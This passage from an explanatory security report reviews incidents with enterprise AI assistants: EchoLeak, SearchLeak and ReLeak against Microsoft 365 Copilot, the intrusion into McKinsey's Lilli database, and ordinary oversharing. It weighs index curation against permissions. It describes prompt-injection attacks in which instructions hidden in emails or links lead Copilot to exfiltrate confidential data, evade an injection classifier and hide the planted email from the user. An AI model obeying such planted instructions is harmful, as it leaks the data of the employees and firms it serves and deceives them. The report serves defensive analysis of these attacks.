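Copilot's customers can't inspect its index that way, but they can test its answers. After the fix arrived, the writer at Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The writer says Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release. The writer also recommends hiding sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot, but that setting doesn't apply to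 mailboxes, so it wouldn't have helped here.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which an outsider could extract a firm's data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to use Copilot afterwards. When she asked a work question, the search could place the email in the model's context beside the firm's own documents. Instructions hidden in the email then led Copilot to include confidential details in its answer in a form that made her software send them to the attacker.

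*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, describes three defences that the attack got past. One was a classifier meant to recognise planted instructions, which missed them because they read like an ordinary request to a colleague. The others were a filter that removed outside links from answers and a rule limiting which websites Copilot's interface could load images from. None of the three controlled which documents the employee could retrieve. The permission check worked correctly throughout. Copilot acted for her, so it could fetch any file she was allowed to read.

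Nobody is known to have stolen anything this way. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, before the details became public. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not exploited the flaw. It also gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10, but that score measures what an attacker could do and isn't evidence of theft. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of such an attack "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a live product, which can suggest that data was stolen, but they also report no evidence of its use outside research.

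Control over the corpus could have helped in two ways. Keeping confidential files out of the employee's reach would have left less to steal, and keeping outsiders' emails away from the model would have stopped the instructions from reaching it. Reddy and Gujral treat retrieving an outsider's email into an internal context as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. They propose putting outside text between tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. That still relies on the model to follow one set of instructions and ignore another, which it failed to do in this incident.

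Microsoft has since begun to offer the stricter option. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting from August 2026 that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default, and turning it on would prevent Tom's assistant from helping him with customers' emails.

### SearchLeak

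A year after EchoLeak, Varonis found a way to attack Copilot with a link instead of a planted document. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing the attacker's instructions. If an employee clicked it, Copilot Enterprise Search ran the attacker's query on the employee's account, and the result went to the attacker. Screening the corpus for malicious text would not have stopped this attack, because the instructions never passed through the index.

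Varonis says an attacker could have reached emails, calendar entries and indexed files, including salary information and acquisition plans. Its written example extracts only the subject line of one email, though that can contain a login code. The wider claim is plausible because Copilot searches files with the user's permissions. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it before Varonis published. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale, a medium rating, because the victim has to click. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

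Dor Yardeni, who directs security research at Varonis, told Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, that the potential damage "effectively spans everything the user can access". This gives a firm a reason to correct the pay file's permissions even if it trusts all 400 employees. Suppose an attacker sends everyone such a link and each person has a 1% chance of clicking, independently of the others. If all 400 can read the pay file, the chance that at least one click puts it within the attacker's reach is

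1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 98%

If only the HR officer and the four directors can read it, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The benefit is smaller against an attacker who knows whom to target and writes a convincing message to each director.

Permissions can do little to protect the mailbox, because its owner needs to read it. The Next Web identifies login codes and password-reset links as the most urgent targets, since they often remain valid for several minutes. It also argues that future flaws would expose less if Copilot indexed less content. Indexing less works well for old project sites but less well for recent email, which is among the things people most want an assistant to search.

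### ReLeak and the wait for a repair

In August 2026, Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, which Microsoft had also fixed (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). On 3 December, Simonovich disclosed three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak* (2026). He works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in 2025, and the same team had found EchoLeak.

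Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three attacks that each began with an unread email. One sent data out of the firm through images, another through files that Copilot had created, and the third through the tool Copilot uses to run program code. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of them. Cato knows of no affected customers.

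Each new ability gave Copilot another way to send data out, so Microsoft had to secure each one separately. A file that Copilot can't retrieve can't leak through any of them, as long as an attacker can't change the permissions.

The time Microsoft took to fix these flaws is also a practical reason to limit retrieval. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so the last flaw stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft knew of it. Fixing EchoLeak took about four months. Customers couldn't repair the flaws themselves and had no way of knowing about them until publication. They could control how much Copilot could retrieve for each employee and, once Microsoft offered the setting, whether it read outsiders' email.

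### An intruder in the index: McKinsey's Lilli

In all of these attacks on Copilot, the attacker had to make the assistant fetch something. At the consulting firm McKinsey, an intruder reached the database of the firm's assistant directly.

McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, searches more than 100,000 documents for a workforce of over 43,000. On 28 February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall directed an autonomous software agent at it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started without a password and could read and change the whole production database within two hours. It got in through parts of the system that required no login and a well-known type of database fault. CodeWall lists what was within reach:

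- 3.68 million chunks from the document index, with the storage locations of the original files
- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- the names of 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts

CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw but not CodeWall's figures. It reports that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

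The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. CodeWall says that employees used Lilli to discuss client engagements and that the attack returned live data. It also says that it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws. If so, most of its figures are counts of what the agent could have read, and the agent may have read very little. Retellings omit this distinction. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026), for example, reports that the agent "accessed" more than 46.5 million messages. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing, and its account ends with an invitation to potential customers.

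Access control lists on the chunks would have given little protection, because the assistant's permission check runs when someone asks the assistant a question, and an intruder with the database's own rights bypasses it. Row-level security could have helped only if it had also restricted the account that ran the intruder's commands. Leaving a document out of the index would have kept its chunks out of the intruder's reach. This is the clearest case here in which indexing fewer documents protects more than restricting who may retrieve them.

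The chat history may have been the more sensitive collection, though, and a limit on how long Lilli kept conversations would have reduced it, which a smaller index would not. CodeWall puts Lilli's use at more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt and each answer counts as one message, a 90-day limit would have left roughly 3 million messages instead of 46.5 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses Lilli alongside another case in which a researcher found about 4 terabytes of unprotected data, including customers' names, home addresses and voice recordings. It attributes the exposure to a common configuration mistake, made worse by logging every interaction.

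The database also held Lilli's standing instructions, including those on what to refuse. According to CodeWall, an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command. Prompt instructions are a weak control even when the model receives them intact. Write access could also have put any permissions stored in the database at risk, so controls applied earlier in the pipeline need protection from tampering too.

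### Oversharing that nobody reports

Cases like Tom's need no attacker or software fault, and are probably far more common than the ones above. Public accounts of them rarely name the organisation. No companies are named in the cases Bargury described to John, for example. Yet 29% of respondents to ShareGate's survey, about 500 people, reported such a case. Even allowing for false alarms, the gap between their answers and the public record is very large.

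A firm has little reason to publicise such a case. If Tom reads Priya's salary and mentions it to someone, the HR officer will correct the permissions and hope the matter ends there. If he tells nobody, the firm may never find out.

Security companies have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic discovery helps them sell their products. They found every flaw described here except the February fault, which customers reported. The flaws are well established, because Microsoft and McKinsey confirmed and fixed them. But researchers choose their targets and publish the attacks that worked without saying how many failed. Office 365 IT Pros reports that Copilot has 15 million paid seats, which makes it an attractive target. The number of Copilot flaws on record is therefore no evidence that rival assistants are safer.

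Incident databases don't remove this bias. The AI Incident Database's record of the Lilli intrusion, for example, rests on CodeWall's own post.

Reports that nobody exploited a flaw also have limits. EchoLeak's hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image. The absence of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that no attack occurred. Microsoft's own records are better evidence, if they would show such an attack.

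Prevented leaks usually leave no record. If a firm keeps its pay file out of the index, an employee who asks about pay might get an answer from the staff handbook, and nobody would log a success for curation. Incident counts can therefore be a misleading way to compare controls. Suppose 10,000 firms rely on output filters and 1% have a leak in a year, while 500 firms rely on a restricted corpus and 10% have one. There would be 100 incidents at the firms using filters and 50 at the firms using restricted corpora, even though the filters failed a tenth as often.

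The cases are more useful for tracing how particular controls fail. The table's columns on the index and permissions are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Incident | Known harm | What failed | Fewer documents in the index | Tighter permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot fault, early 2026 | Copilot summarised users' own labelled emails for them | The DLP rule on labels | Protects any email left out | No effect, because users may read their own mail |
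| EchoLeak, 2025 | None known | Detection of planted instructions, and controls on output | Blocks the attack if outsiders' email is left out; otherwise leaves less to steal | Leave less to steal |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | None known | Handling of instructions in a link, and controls on output | Leaves less to steal | Leave less to steal, except from the victim's mailbox |
| ReLeak, 2026 | None known | Detection of planted instructions, and controls on three ways out | As for EchoLeak | Leave less to steal |
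| Lilli, 2026 | A security company entered the database; McKinsey found no evidence of access to client data | Login checks and database security | Exposes fewer chunks, but the same chat history | Little effect, because the intruder bypassed the assistant |
| Ordinary oversharing | Survey respondents and a security company report cases, mostly without names | Permissions at the source | Protects any file left out | Prevent it |
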